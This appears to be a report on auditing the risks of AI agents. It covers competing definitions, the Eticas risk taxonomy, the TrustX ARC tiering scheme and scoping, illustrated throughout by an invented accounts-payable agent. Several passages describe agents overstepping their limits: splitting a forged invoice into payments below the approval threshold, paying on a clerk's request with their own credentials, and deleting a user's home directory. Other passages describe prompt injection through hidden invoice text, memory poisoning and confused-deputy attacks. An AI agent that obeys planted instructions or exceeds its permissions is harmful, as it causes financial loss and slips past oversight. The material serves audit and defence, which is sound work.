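# Auditing the risks of AI agents while definitions and methods are provisional

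## What AI agents are, and what makes a risk category provisional

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, often over many steps, with limited supervision. Most of today's agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. A chatbot's work ends with that text, and a person decides what to do with it. In an agent, other software turns some of the text into calls to tools. A tool is anything the agent can call to read or change the world outside the model, such as email, a database or a payment system. According to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, agents can cause harm directly, whereas chatbots often cause it when someone acts on their output.

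Auditors have begun to examine AI agents, although there is still no agreement on what counts as an agent, which risks are specific to agents, or how to measure those risks.

### How an agent works

An AI agent runs in a loop, and *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how public bodies and companies define these systems, sets out the steps. Software around the model gives it a goal and some background, and the model writes text. The software treats part of that text as a tool call, runs the call, and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until a stopping condition is met.

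An accounts-payable agent, invented here as an example, reads suppliers' invoices and matches them to purchase orders and delivery notes. It handles 4,000 invoices a month and can pay up to 5,000 euros without approval. An invoice arrives for 40 office chairs at 80 euros each. The model first outputs a request for the purchase order. The software fetches the order, and it matches the invoice. The model then requests the delivery note, which lists only 36 chairs. Nobody wrote a rule for this shortfall, so the agent might pay 2,880 euros for the chairs that came, email the supplier, or hold the invoice for a clerk. The software carries out whichever action the model's text names, if the agent's permissions allow it.

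An agent's permissions are what its accounts and credentials allow it to do, regardless of its instructions. If the 5,000-euro limit exists only as a sentence in the instructions, and the bank credentials allow payments of any amount, then the model's output alone determines whether a 50,000-euro invoice is paid. If the payment system itself rejects payments above the limit, the limit holds regardless of what the model writes.

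Osmond and Jego argue that regulators who write about AI that "reasons" and "decides" are looking in the wrong place, because what an outsider can check is engineers' choices about instructions, permissions and surrounding code. This is sound advice on where to start. But they also describe an agent's behaviour as strictly bounded by its instructions and permissions, which can't be right about instructions. Elsewhere in the paper, they themselves dismiss a safeguard that relies on the model's own reasoning as prompt engineering rather than a structural constraint. Permissions limit which payments an agent can make, but the model's output determines which of those it does make, so an auditor has to examine behaviour as well as configuration.

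An agent's behaviour is harder to predict than that of ordinary software. Inria's *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy paper from the French computer science institute, points out that conventional programs give identical outputs for identical inputs and state, whereas the models inside agents are probabilistic and may not. A supplier can also update the model without telling anyone. An agent that handled the chair invoice correctly on Monday may handle it differently on Thursday. The model usually stays fixed while the agent works, and what vendors call its memory is text that the software stores and feeds back to the model later.

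### Competing definitions

The meaning of "agent" was in dispute long before language models. *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025) describes the mix of meanings that research fields adapted to their own needs, and a newer habit of using "agent" and "agentic" interchangeably for anything along a spectrum. Osmond and Jego reviewed eleven frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI.

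Some of the disagreement is about how many agents are involved. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose work many governments draw on, compares the definitions in use in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. Its companion article, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, treats "AI agent" and "agentic AI" as related but not interchangeable. An AI agent perceives and acts with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that split up a complex objective and work on it over longer periods. That is close to the usual meaning of a multi-agent system, in which several agents pass each other tasks or information, or act on the same resources. Osmond and Jego reject the distinction because one model in a loop with write access to a live database can do plenty of damage alone. The distinction matters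 to auditors because a company policy that covers only "agentic AI" could miss the invoice system, which is an AI agent on the OECD's terms but probably not agentic AI.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines "AI agent" much more broadly, as anything automated that senses its environment, responds, and acts to achieve its goals. "Automated" means only that it works without human intervention under specified conditions. The definition doesn't require a language model, planning or learning, so a twenty-line script that watches a folder and pays every invoice whose total equals its purchase order would arguably fit. The standard sets a very high bar for autonomy, which it reserves for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside control. The accounts-payable agent can't change its goal, so in ISO/IEC vocabulary it is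 an agent but not an autonomous one.

The wording looks stable for now. The Slovenian edition from SIST (2026) keeps it. A draft amendment to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) concerns generative AI in general and is listed for publication in March 2027.

A definition that takes in both the script and the agent gives an auditor little help in telling them apart. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, gave up on a yes-or-no answer and proposed four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

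- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without a concrete specification of how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

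Chan and colleagues use a literature review as an example. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers and compiles the notes. A more agentic system does all of this when given the topic. In their view, autonomy alone doesn't make a system an agent. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't count them as agents because the robots affect only the product in front of them.

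In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) combine the ISO/IEC definition with these four dimensions and rate two systems on them. A procurement agent that reads and matches invoices and raises exceptions, without approval between steps, rates high on all four. A classifier that scores an application for a human decider rates low on all four and, in their view, needs only a conventional model audit. The ratings are slightly less clear-cut for the accounts-payable agent and a credit-scoring classifier.

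| Dimension | Accounts-payable agent | Credit-scoring classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | High: the goal is a correctly settled invoice, and nobody has scripted every mismatch | Low: it turns a fixed set of inputs into one score |
| Directness of impact | High up to 5,000 euros, lower above that, where a person must approve | Low while a loan officer decides, high if software rejects applicants on the score alone |
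| Goal-directedness | High: it takes step after step until the invoice is paid or handed over | Low in use, although its training minimised a measurable error |
| Long-term planning | Moderate: the steps on one invoice depend on each other, sometimes over days, but most invoices are separate | Low, unless a forecast of repayment over several years counts |

The last two entries for the classifier are debatable. Under a literal reading of the definitions, any model with a measurable training objective and a distant forecast horizon has both properties to some degree. Ghanem and Al-Bander's "low on all four" follows the purpose of the dimensions more than their wording. Chan and colleagues give no scale or cut-off for the dimensions, so two careful auditors could rate the same system differently. The entries for directness depend on the deployment as much as on the model. If the lender removes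 the loan officer, the classifier's directness increases even if its code stays the same.

Osmond and Jego object to any sliding scale of agency. They criticise the "varying levels of autonomy" in the EU AI Act and similar texts, but their argument would also apply to Chan and colleagues. They argue that the loop and the tools turn a language model into an agent, that this is a structural change, and that a scale running from heavily prompted chatbots to payment agents hides it. They are right that an auditor can settle the structural question by checking whether the software runs the model's tool calls. But systems that have the loop still differ in degree. An agent that can pay 5,000 euros unsupervised needs a different audit from one that can pay 50. Osmond and Jego themselves call one design "highly agentic" and credit another with "very limited real-world agency". The two views can be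 combined by treating the loop as a threshold and Chan and colleagues' four dimensions as a rough measure of how far past it a system has gone.

Calling software an agent need not excuse people from responsibility for what it does, though some worry that it will. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from responsibility. Employers can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and a company can likewise be responsible for its agents. If an agent pays a forged invoice, the audit finding concerns the company that gave it the bank credentials.

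### What an audit does

An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a report that others can rely on. If one criterion is that a named employee approves every payment above 5,000 euros, the auditor can pull a month of payment records and count the larger payments that lack approval. If the criterion is instead that the agent should handle payments "appropriately", the auditor can't report a finding from the same records until someone decides what "appropriately" means. Criteria also limit what readers can conclude from an audit, since an agent could satisfy the approval rule while paying forged invoices for 4,900 euros. Ghanem and Al-Bander, whose protocol grades only the independence of an audit, warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides "only well-attested irrelevance". The choice of criteria is unusually open for agents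 because laws and standards so far offer little guidance on them.

### Emerging and established risks

Auditors therefore need a way to mark which parts of their subject have settled. Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, does this in its structured list of risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) presents version 3.0.0 of the list, dated July 2026, which has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 active subcategories. Each concept is labelled "emerging" or "established". Eticas explains on its site that this maturity label reflects how settled a risk's definition and assessment methods are.

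An established concept has a stable definition, mappings to outside frameworks, and a completed list of mechanisms. A mapping records which item in an outside framework, such as the EU AI Act, corresponds to the risk and how closely. A mechanism is a concrete, testable way the risk can occur. For the risk that the accounts-payable agent exceeds its authority, one mechanism would be splitting a 9,000-euro invoice into two payments of 4,500 euros. Emerging concepts stay in Eticas's internal version until they meet these criteria. Eight of the 10 categories have met them, but only 32 of the 70 subcategories have.

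Eticas first listed Agentic AI as an emerging risk category and later as an established one. An early public version of its list, 0.3.0, had seven established categories and nothing on agents. Version 1.1 added Agentic AI as an emerging, internal-only category with two sub-groups and seven subcategories. In the current version, the two sub-groups are Autonomous Actions and Tool Use, which covers what a single agent does in the world, and Multi-agent Integrity, which covers failures across several agents. After framework mappings and pilot work on testing the risks had accumulated, Eticas made Agentic AI its eighth established category in version 1.2 and made it visible to the public.

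Eticas labels its Agentic AI risk category "established" in a machine-readable release, but less is settled than the label suggests. The category's entry describes its initial scope as deliberately limited to the main risks for businesses. It leaves out memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material in the text an agent stores and later reads back. Version 3.0.0 relates that attack to the Security and Misuse category instead. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe executable assessments, which carry a test result through to a severity grade, for five categories, but not for Agentic AI. They have run the full process on real measurements only for privacy and bias. For agents, then, "established" means an agreed vocabulary and some pilot testing. Eticas is also applying the label to its own work, and another audit firm might reasonably have waited longer before using it.

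### Two ways in which a risk depends on the audit

Agent risks also vary in scope, tests and severity from one audit to the next, because no general standard sets these and auditors have to decide them each time.

Whether the Agentic AI category applies at all depends on the system. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the example of a résumé-screening tool, which calls for work on bias, privacy, governance and transparency, and an autonomous vehicle, which also raises reliability, security and agentic risks. In the machine-readable release from Eticas, the scope of Agentic AI is "LLM", for large language model, while the scope of the other seven public categories is "ALL". An auditor can usually leave the category out for the credit-scoring classifier, but not for the accounts-payable agent.

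The phrase's other sense concerns what the category contains. Eticas built its list from audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the result "a residue of practice, not a neutral partition of the risk space". The best-developed parts are those the auditors had to make testable for client work. This method produces a usable list, but it may be incomplete because auditors find only the failures that their past clients' systems could produce. The agentic deployments the team mentions are retrieval assistants and conversational platforms for assessing job candidates. These are only examples, but neither sounds like software that pays suppliers. An auditor of the accounts-payable agent will probably find mechanisms that nobody has written down yet. The Eticas team expects the taxonomy's boundaries to change as others use it.

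### Importance and maturity

The label "emerging" describes how well auditors can define and measure a risk, not how much harm it could do. Environmental impact, for example, is an established category on which frameworks agree unusually well, but it is unlikely to be the most pressing concern about an agent with bank credentials. Official attention is also a poor guide to a risk's importance. MIT's AI Risk Repository, which tracks how governance documents cover different risks, finds multi-agent risks among the less-covered subjects. It suggests that such patterns may reflect how mature a topic is in policy discussion or whether technical and legal frameworks for it exist.

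A technology can be widely used before it has settled. Inria consulted 30 companies across the G7 countries. About a third had put agentic systems into production, but fewer than a quarter thought the technology was stable enough for real-world use. The sample is small, but the findings fit the OECD's warning against confusing adoption with maturity.

Loss of meaningful human control is the clearest example of a grave risk that is poorly measured. The Eticas taxonomy places it under Autonomy and Agency, one of its two categories that are still emerging. Inria doubts that technical means of controlling agents will keep up with their growing capabilities. At the company with the accounts-payable agent, control over large payments depends on a clerk who must approve anything above 5,000 euros. If the clerk approves 200 such payments a month and has not rejected one since spring, the agent may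 be very accurate, or the clerk may have stopped reading them. An auditor could time the approvals or submit some false invoices as a test, but there is no agreed threshold for when approval stops being control. If the auditor dropped the question because its category is still emerging, the check on the company's largest payments would go unexamined.

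## Deciding whether an audit should cover agent risks, and how deeply

Before testing anything, an auditor has to find the company's agents, record what each one can do, and decide whether the audit should cover agent risks and how deeply. Later work rarely corrects mistakes made at this stage, because auditors don't test agents they left out of the scope.

### Finding the agents

The company bought its accounts-payable agent under a contract, so the finance director will mention it to the auditor. The director may not know about a second agent, which a purchasing clerk built to chase late deliveries. It reads the clerk's mailbox and replies to suppliers. *Double Agents* (Browne, Capel and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the European data protection confederation CEDPO, calls such systems "shadow agentic AI", after "shadow IT", the software that staff install without telling management. It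 cites a Microsoft report that over 80% of Fortune 500 companies have active agents made with low-code or no-code tools. The figure doesn't show how many of those agents management doesn't know about, but it suggests that staff no longer need a developer to make one.

Companies have had forgotten software robots for years. Browne and colleagues point out that those robots keep repeating the same defined process, whereas an agent may look for another way to do its task when the usual one is blocked. They also warn that hidden agents may learn over time, though most current agents do so only by storing more text and having their models updated.

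As a remedy, Browne and colleagues want data protection and AI governance officers to keep an inventory of every agent, with business areas required to report new ones. This relies on self-reporting, and staff who built an agent without asking are probably the least likely to report it. An auditor can compare the inventory with records kept for other reasons, such as lists of accounts and access keys issued to software, charges from model providers on company cards, and the administrator's view of any office software in which staff can build agents. An agent needs a model and usually an account, so it should appear in at least one of these records.

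### Recording what each agent can do

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights, and note that traditional access control governs only data access. The accounts-payable agent needs data access to read a supplier's payment history, and an inference right to conclude from it that the supplier is short of cash. Having a payment tool is a tool right, and being allowed to send 5,000 euros through it without approval is an action right. An inventory that records only "has access to the finance system" would miss most of these distinctions.

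A usable entry also names an owner and says what the agent remembers and which systems it can change.

| Entry | Accounts-payable agent | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Ask who can switch the agent off, and watch that person do it on a test copy |
| Tools | Purchase orders, delivery notes, supplier records, email, bank payments | The tool list in the software that runs the agent |
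| Permissions | Payments up to 5,000 euros without approval | The limits that the bank's system applies to the agent's credentials |
| Memory | Notes on each open invoice | The stored text |
| Systems it can change | Accounting ledger, supplier records, bank account | The access rights in each system |

The last column matters because written policy is an unreliable guide to an agent's permissions. Browne and colleagues describe a significant gap between what many companies currently tell their agents not to do and what they technically prevent. Suppose the company's policy sets the limit at 5,000 euros, but an administrator gave the agent a former manager's credentials, which allow 50,000. An auditor who copies the limit from the policy will plan an audit of a less dangerous agent than the one in use. An agent may also have permissions that no policy mentions. If the administrator copied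 a clerk's access rights, the agent may be able to change suppliers' bank details, though nobody intended it to.

### Deciding whether agent risks are in scope

An audit should cover agent risks if software runs the model's tool calls and at least one tool can change something or send information out. The clerk's delivery-chasing agent meets this test even though it can't spend money.

Vendors' labels aren't enough to decide whether an audit should cover agent risks, because a product sold as an "invoice assistant" may pay invoices, and one sold as an "agent" may be a fixed script. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) includes a checklist for judging how agentic a system is. A system has minimal agency if it pursues a goal, receives information from its environment and can affect that environment. It counts as fully agentic if it also works in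 repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a defined stopping condition. But the user first picks one of seven agent types, and the checklist drops properties that don't usually apply to that type. A "knowledge assistant", for example, can reach minimal agency without being able to act. An auditor who picks the type from the vendor's brochure could therefore leave out a property that matters to the audit.

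Whether a financial statement audit should cover an agent depends on whether the agent affects the accounts. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, issued a practice aid called *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the aid advises auditors to find out early how much the company's financial reporting depends on AI. The dependence is direct when AI does some of the accounting, and indirect when AI in another part of the business affects the figures. The accounts-payable agent is a direct case. An agent in the warehouse that writes delivery notes would be an indirect one, because the company pays suppliers based on those notes.

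The AICPA also wants auditors to distinguish AI from standard automation, since the difference may affect their risk assessment. They should consider whether the data behind a system is accurate, complete and relevant enough to rely on. The audit team may need AI knowledge, data skills and outside specialists as well as auditing expertise. According to *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026), the AICPA's aid also covers how to determine whether a company's use of AI affects its financial reporting and the application of professional standards.

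US auditors already had to understand a company's IT environment, risks and controls, as Ho explains in *AICPA Issues Technical Q&As on Technology Use in Financial Statement Audits*. The practice aid makes AI an explicit part of that work but gives less help with agents. The specific risks Bacudo lists are data and model risks, hallucinations, explainability and bias, and none directly concerns what a system has permission to do. The AICPA plans to add more detailed guidance on assessing the risk of material misstatement and evaluating evidence when a company uses AI. For now, an auditor can use the aid to establish that the accounts-payable agent matters to the accounts, but will need something else to decide how closely to examine it.

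### What sets the depth of the audit

A light audit of an agent might check its inventory entry and permissions and sample its records. A deep audit would add adversarial tests and a step-by-step review of the agent's actions. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) bases the choice of audit tier on autonomy, blast radius (how far damage could spread) and irreversibility. Access to sensitive data should also count, because an agent can do harm by disclosing information without changing anything.

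Autonomy determines how many mistakes a person has a chance to catch. Blast radius is easy to underestimate if you look at only one limit. The 5,000-euro limit applies to each payment, so with 4,000 invoices a month and no daily cap, the agent could in principle send out 20 million euros a month. That is very unlikely, but a daily cap of 100,000 euros would reduce the possible loss with little effort, so an auditor should check for one.

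Whether an action can be reversed depends on its timing as well as its type. The company can delete a draft payment and may recover a transfer if it notices within hours, but it probably can't recover the money once a fraudster has emptied the receiving account. The sensitive data includes confidential supplier prices and, on invoices from sole traders, personal details that data protection law covers.

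### The TrustX ARC framework

ARC turns factors like these into a score. Liu and colleagues at the Responsible AI Institute published it in July 2026 for organisations that build their own agents. The user records the agent's type, completes the agency checklist, chooses one of five autonomy levels and scores twelve dimensions from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The autonomy levels come from earlier work by Feng and colleagues and run from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch.

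The tier then follows from the scores:

- Tier 1, low risk, requires a 1 on every dimension and an average below 1.5.
- Tier 2, medium risk, applies if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels L3 and L4 also lift borderline cases from low to medium.
- Tier 3, high risk, applies if any dimension scores 3 or the autonomy level is L5.

Liu and colleagues call this a "critical dimension" approach, meant to stop low scores from offsetting a high one in an average. They still use the average to separate low from medium risk, but under their own rule it can't do that. The average can reach 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or more, and a single 2 already puts the agent in Tier 2. Leaving aside the adjustments for autonomy level, the tier is the highest of the twelve scores.

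Each tier has suggested controls. Tier 1 calls for documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 adds limits on behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 adds outside validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and may require board approval before deployment. A separate checklist of factors, such as financial transactions and personal data, affects which controls ARC recommends but not the tier. A multi-agent system takes the highest tier of any agent in it.

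The evidence that ARC works is thin. Liu and colleagues score seven typical agents but describe the scores as illustrative, and they report no trial in which two assessors score the same system. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that the result is a snapshot. Four of the agents fall in Tier 3, none in Tier 1, and three in Tier 2, including even a coding tool that only suggests text.

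One profile also contradicts the scoring rubric. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents as able to execute financial or commercial actions, and full authority to execute transactions scores 3 on the rubric. Yet their example transaction agent scores 1 for action authority, the score for systems that only read or advise. Its total of 15 puts it in Tier 2, but a 3 for action authority would put it in Tier 3. If the framework's designers can differ from their own rubric by two points on the dimension that matters most for a transaction agent, other users probably will too.

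### Tiering the accounts-payable agent twice

The table below applies the rubric to two versions of the accounts-payable agent. The first can pay up to 5,000 euros, and nobody watches those payments as they go out. The company has withdrawn the second version's bank credentials, so it drafts payments for a clerk to release. Both can email suppliers, and both keep notes only while an invoice is open.

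| Dimension | What scores 1, and what scores 3 | Can pay | Can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Approval of every action; no live oversight | 3 | 2 |
| Decision scope | A specific task; the whole enterprise | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions; continuous feedback loops | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority | Reading or advising; executing transactions | 3 | 2 |
| System reach | One internal system; third-party systems | 3 | 2 |
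| Blast radius | One user; the enterprise or the public | 3 | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory; long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible; irreversible | 3 | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone; directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data; regulated data | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines nothing; combines data across sessions | 2 | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs; external routes | 3 | 3 |
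| **Total (average)** | | **28 (2.33)** | **23 (1.92)** |
| **Tier** | | **3** | **3** |

Removing the agent's power to make payments lowers five scores but leaves the tier unchanged, because the agent can still email data outside the company. If the clerk also has to send the emails, data egress falls from 3 to 2 and the agent moves to Tier 2. The company could then skip the outside validation and board approval that Tier 3 may require. But an assessor who treats sole traders' bank details as regulated data would score data sensitivity at 3, which would return the agent to Tier 3.

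Someone who saw only the tiers would conclude that email matters more than the ability to spend 20 million euros a month. Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that ARC is too strict, and reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. That rule is reasonable for deciding which agents need strong safeguards, but less useful for dividing up an auditor's time, since an agent that answers questions from regulated records shares a tier with a surgical robot. An auditor who uses ARC should record the twelve scores alongside the tier and test hardest where the scores are worst.

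### Autonomy levels and continuous dimensions

A scheme of autonomy levels is simpler. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines levels running from reactive execution through decision support, supervised action and goal-directed autonomy to delegated operational authority. It rates what an agent technically can do separately from what its organisation allows it to do, and describes a data engineering agent whose organisation deliberately held it to a level below its capability. Under this scheme, withdrawing the accounts-payable agent's bank credentials lowers its allowed autonomy, perhaps to supervised action, but leaves its capability unchanged. This describes the change better than ARC's unchanged tier does. But a level doesn't reflect the size of the payments, so an auditor still needs the other factors to decide how deep the audit should go.

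Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, object to fixed classes because systems change after they are classified. They would track three continuous dimensions instead: who holds the authority to decide, how independently the system operates, and who is accountable. Categories would be defined by thresholds along those dimensions, which regulators or companies could adjust as evidence accumulates. They model this on credit scoring, where a lender keeps the same score but moves the cut-off when the economy changes.

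Their argument exposes a weakness in the second column of the table. The clerk has 4,000 drafts to release each month, which is about 190 each working day, or one every two and a half minutes with no time for anything else. Engin and Hand call the point at which people can no longer check every output the verification-to-delegation threshold. Past it, they recommend statistical checks and better handling of exceptions. If the clerk releases everything unread, the agent can in practice make payments again, but its ARC score for autonomy remains 2. The clerk's rejection rate would show some of this drift, much as Engin and Hand suggest measuring how often doctors override a diagnostic system. A low rate is ambiguous, as it is for the large payments, so the auditor would also need to know how many errors the clerk missed.

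Engin and Hand admit that nobody has yet developed validated measures of their dimensions, and they offer the dimensions as a complement to fixed tiers. They also recognise that constantly shifting categories would confuse the people who have to follow them. In an audit, a company could also move a threshold just as its agent approaches it. For now, it makes sense to fix the tiers before scoring and record the underlying measurements, such as the payment limit, the share of payments made without approval and the clerk's rejection rate. If the limit rises from 5,000 to 50,000 euros, ARC's action-authority score stays at 3, but the recorded limit will show the change.

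### Whether agents need a category of their own

Once the agent is in scope, the auditor has to decide where its risks go in the plan. Galdon Clavell and colleagues gave agents a separate category in the Eticas taxonomy and argue that this exposes a regulatory gap, because the major regulations predate agents. Browne and colleagues note that agents meet the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system but have no category in the Act. Liu and colleagues report that US guidance on model risk in banking leaves out agentic AI. However, these gaps in the rules don't show that the harms are new.

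The opposing view is that security, reliability and governance already cover what agents can do wrong. Politano's work supports this view, although its taxonomy is written for agents. Banks have long recorded operational failures by cause, event and impact, and divided responsibility among engineers, business lines and senior management. Politano concludes that this structure still holds. An unauthorised payment is the same loss whatever triggered it. Prominent incidents often fit existing categories too. One example, cited by Liu and colleagues, is espionage under any security classification. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding assistant against roughly 30 targets, with the agent executing around 80–90% of the attack autonomously.

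Those who defend treating agent risks as a separate category can point to chained actions. Suppose an agent receives an email that appears to come from the office-chair supplier and gives new bank details. The agent updates the supplier's record, and two days later it correctly matches a genuine invoice for 3,200 euros and pays the wrong account. A security reviewer finds no break-in, a reliability reviewer finds accurate matching, and a governance reviewer finds an approved policy and a payment within the limit. Delegated authority creates a similar problem. A purchasing clerk with no right to make payments asks the agent to pay a supplier early, and the agent uses its own credentials to do it.

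An agent's speed makes both worse. Browne and colleagues doubt that a person can keep up with an agent making many small decisions a minute. A clerk who misunderstands a rule may get a few invoices wrong before a colleague notices, but an agent could get a whole day's invoices wrong.

Long before there were agents, auditors checked that nobody who could change a supplier's bank details could also release payments, so the harm in the chair example fits an existing category. But separate teams following separate test plans may each pass their own part. A category for agents is worth having because it gives someone the job of testing the whole chain, as long as the auditor doesn't then report the same failure under every heading that applies.

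### Counting each finding once

To reduce overlap in their list of risks, Galdon Clavell and colleagues split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if auditors would always test them together. They also distinguish risks from the mechanisms that cause them, so that a harm that can happen in several ways counts as one risk.

Under Politano's rule, each incident gets one primary event, however many causes and impacts it has. Suppose an agent receives a forged invoice for 9,000 euros containing a hidden instruction to pay it in two halves. This is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The agent makes two payments of 4,500 euros, and no one approves either. Three reviewers might report this as three findings: a security flaw, a failure to detect a forgery and an agent exceeding its authority. Under Politano's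 method, there is one finding. The causes are the prompt injection and a payment system that doesn't add up related payments, the event is unauthorised execution, and the impact is a loss of 9,000 euros. The security team can refer to the finding without counting it again.

Politano also gives rules for classifying close cases. An event is unauthorised execution if outside manipulation redirected the agent, and an autonomous policy violation if the agent exceeded its limits without such manipulation. Data that leaves the company counts as exfiltration, and data that reaches the wrong person inside it counts as leakage.

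The rules don't cover every case. In one of Politano's examples, a customer exploits weak identity checks to get a refund from an agent, which Politano classifies as external fraud. The forged invoice could arguably be external fraud too. The auditor can decide how to classify such cases in the audit plan before testing starts, for instance by treating hidden instructions as unauthorised execution and a false identity alone as external fraud.

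## Risks from a single agent's actions and tools

A finance director who worries that the accounts-payable agent "might pay the wrong people" has identified a harm, but not yet one specific enough for an auditor to test. It could happen in many ways, and a test that catches one may miss the others.

### Turning a worry into tests

Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that most lists of AI risks mix harms, mechanisms and causes. In their example, "dataset bias" (a mechanism) appears beside "discriminatory outcomes" (a harm) and "lack of team diversity" (a cause). An auditor measures harms, tests mechanisms and recommends changes to causes, so a list that mixes them is hard to turn into a test plan.

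Suppose the harm is that the company pays money it doesn't owe. Three mechanisms that could produce it are:

| Mechanism | Likely cause | Test on a copy of the system |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an invoice twice because the second copy writes the invoice number differently | Purchase orders stay open after payment | Resubmit 100 paid invoices with reformatted numbers and count the second payments |
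| The agent obeys a sentence in an invoice telling it to skip the delivery check | The software feeds suppliers' text and the company's instructions to the model together | Put such a sentence in 100 invoices for missing goods and count the payments |
| The agent pays after the delivery lookup fails | The tool returns an empty result when it fails, and the instructions don't cover that case | Switch off the lookup for 100 invoices for missing goods and count the payments |

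Each test, or probe, exercises one mechanism under set conditions. All three probes also measure the amount paid but not owed, so the auditor can compare their results. The remedies have little in common. For example, closing purchase orders after payment would stop the duplicate payments but would not fix the failed lookups.

The line between cause and mechanism depends on the purpose of the analysis. Politano's method for classifying incidents, which the previous section applied to a forged invoice, treats prompt injection as a cause of the loss. In a test plan, it is more useful to treat prompt injection as a mechanism, because the auditor can trigger it, and to treat whatever in the design lets it work as the cause.

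The plan should also list mechanisms that nobody can test yet. For example, Eticas has no probe for the mixing of different customers' data, but still lists this mechanism as a visible gap in its entry for leaks of personal data.

### Misread instructions and planted ones

People give instructions with gaps that a colleague would fill in. Suppose the head of accounts payable tells an agent to "clear everything outstanding from the chair supplier". Two of the invoices are in dispute, but only the clerk who phoned the supplier knows that. Every component works as designed, but the model receives only the instruction and a list of open invoices, so it outputs a payment call for each one, including the two in dispute.

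*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of agent incidents, attributes 27 to goal overreach, in which the agent acted outside its scope, and 25 to a wrong target. A wrong target means the wrong environment, file path, recipient or amount. For example, paying the disputed invoices would be overreach, while sending the right sum to a supplier with a similar name would be a wrong target. An auditor can test for both by giving the agent instructions with a known gap and counting how often it asks before acting.

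In prompt injection, someone with no right to instruct the model plants an instruction in the material it reads. When an agent processes an invoice, for example, the software combines the company's instructions, the invoice and the results of earlier steps into the model's input. A dishonest supplier can therefore add an instruction to the invoice, perhaps in type too pale for a clerk to notice, and the model may follow it. Developers train models to put the company's instructions first, but this only makes them less likely to follow planted text.

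The harm an agent can cause depends on its tools. An agent that can only read invoices might produce a false summary, while one with email might send a competitor's prices to the supplier. Of the 89 demonstrated attacks in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 76 were prompt injections. They disclosed data in 44 cases and changed systems without authorisation in 27. An auditor who rates prompt injection without looking at the agent's permissions misses how much harm an injection could do.

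### Tools, permissions and outside components

An agent can do harm with a tool that works correctly and that it is authorised to use. The accounts-payable agent might have a tool for merging duplicate supplier records. If it merges the records of two separate companies with similar names, later payments to both go into one bank account. The call appears in the access log as authorised and successful, so to find the fault, the auditor has to compare it with what the company wanted.

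General-purpose tools make that comparison harder. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents against specified failures, describes a case involving a subagent, an agent that another agent starts for part of a task. The subagent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, got the location of the user's home directory wrong in a command and ran a deletion on the directory. According to the proposal, a tool built to delete emails can leave a record of each email, but if the agent deletes the same emails through a command line, a later check can flag only an unapproved command.

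An agent's permissions can be too broad from the start, or someone who lacks those permissions can get the agent to use them on their behalf, as the purchasing clerk did to have a supplier paid early. Security engineers call this second pattern the "confused deputy". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives a procurement example. An organisation grants an agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains enough authority to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent took every action under its own identity.

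Some systems check an agent's permissions only once, when it starts. If the accounts-payable agent starts at nine and an administrator withdraws its access to the bank at noon, it may still be able to pay invoices all afternoon. An auditor can check for this in a few minutes by withdrawing a permission from a running test copy and then asking the agent to use it.

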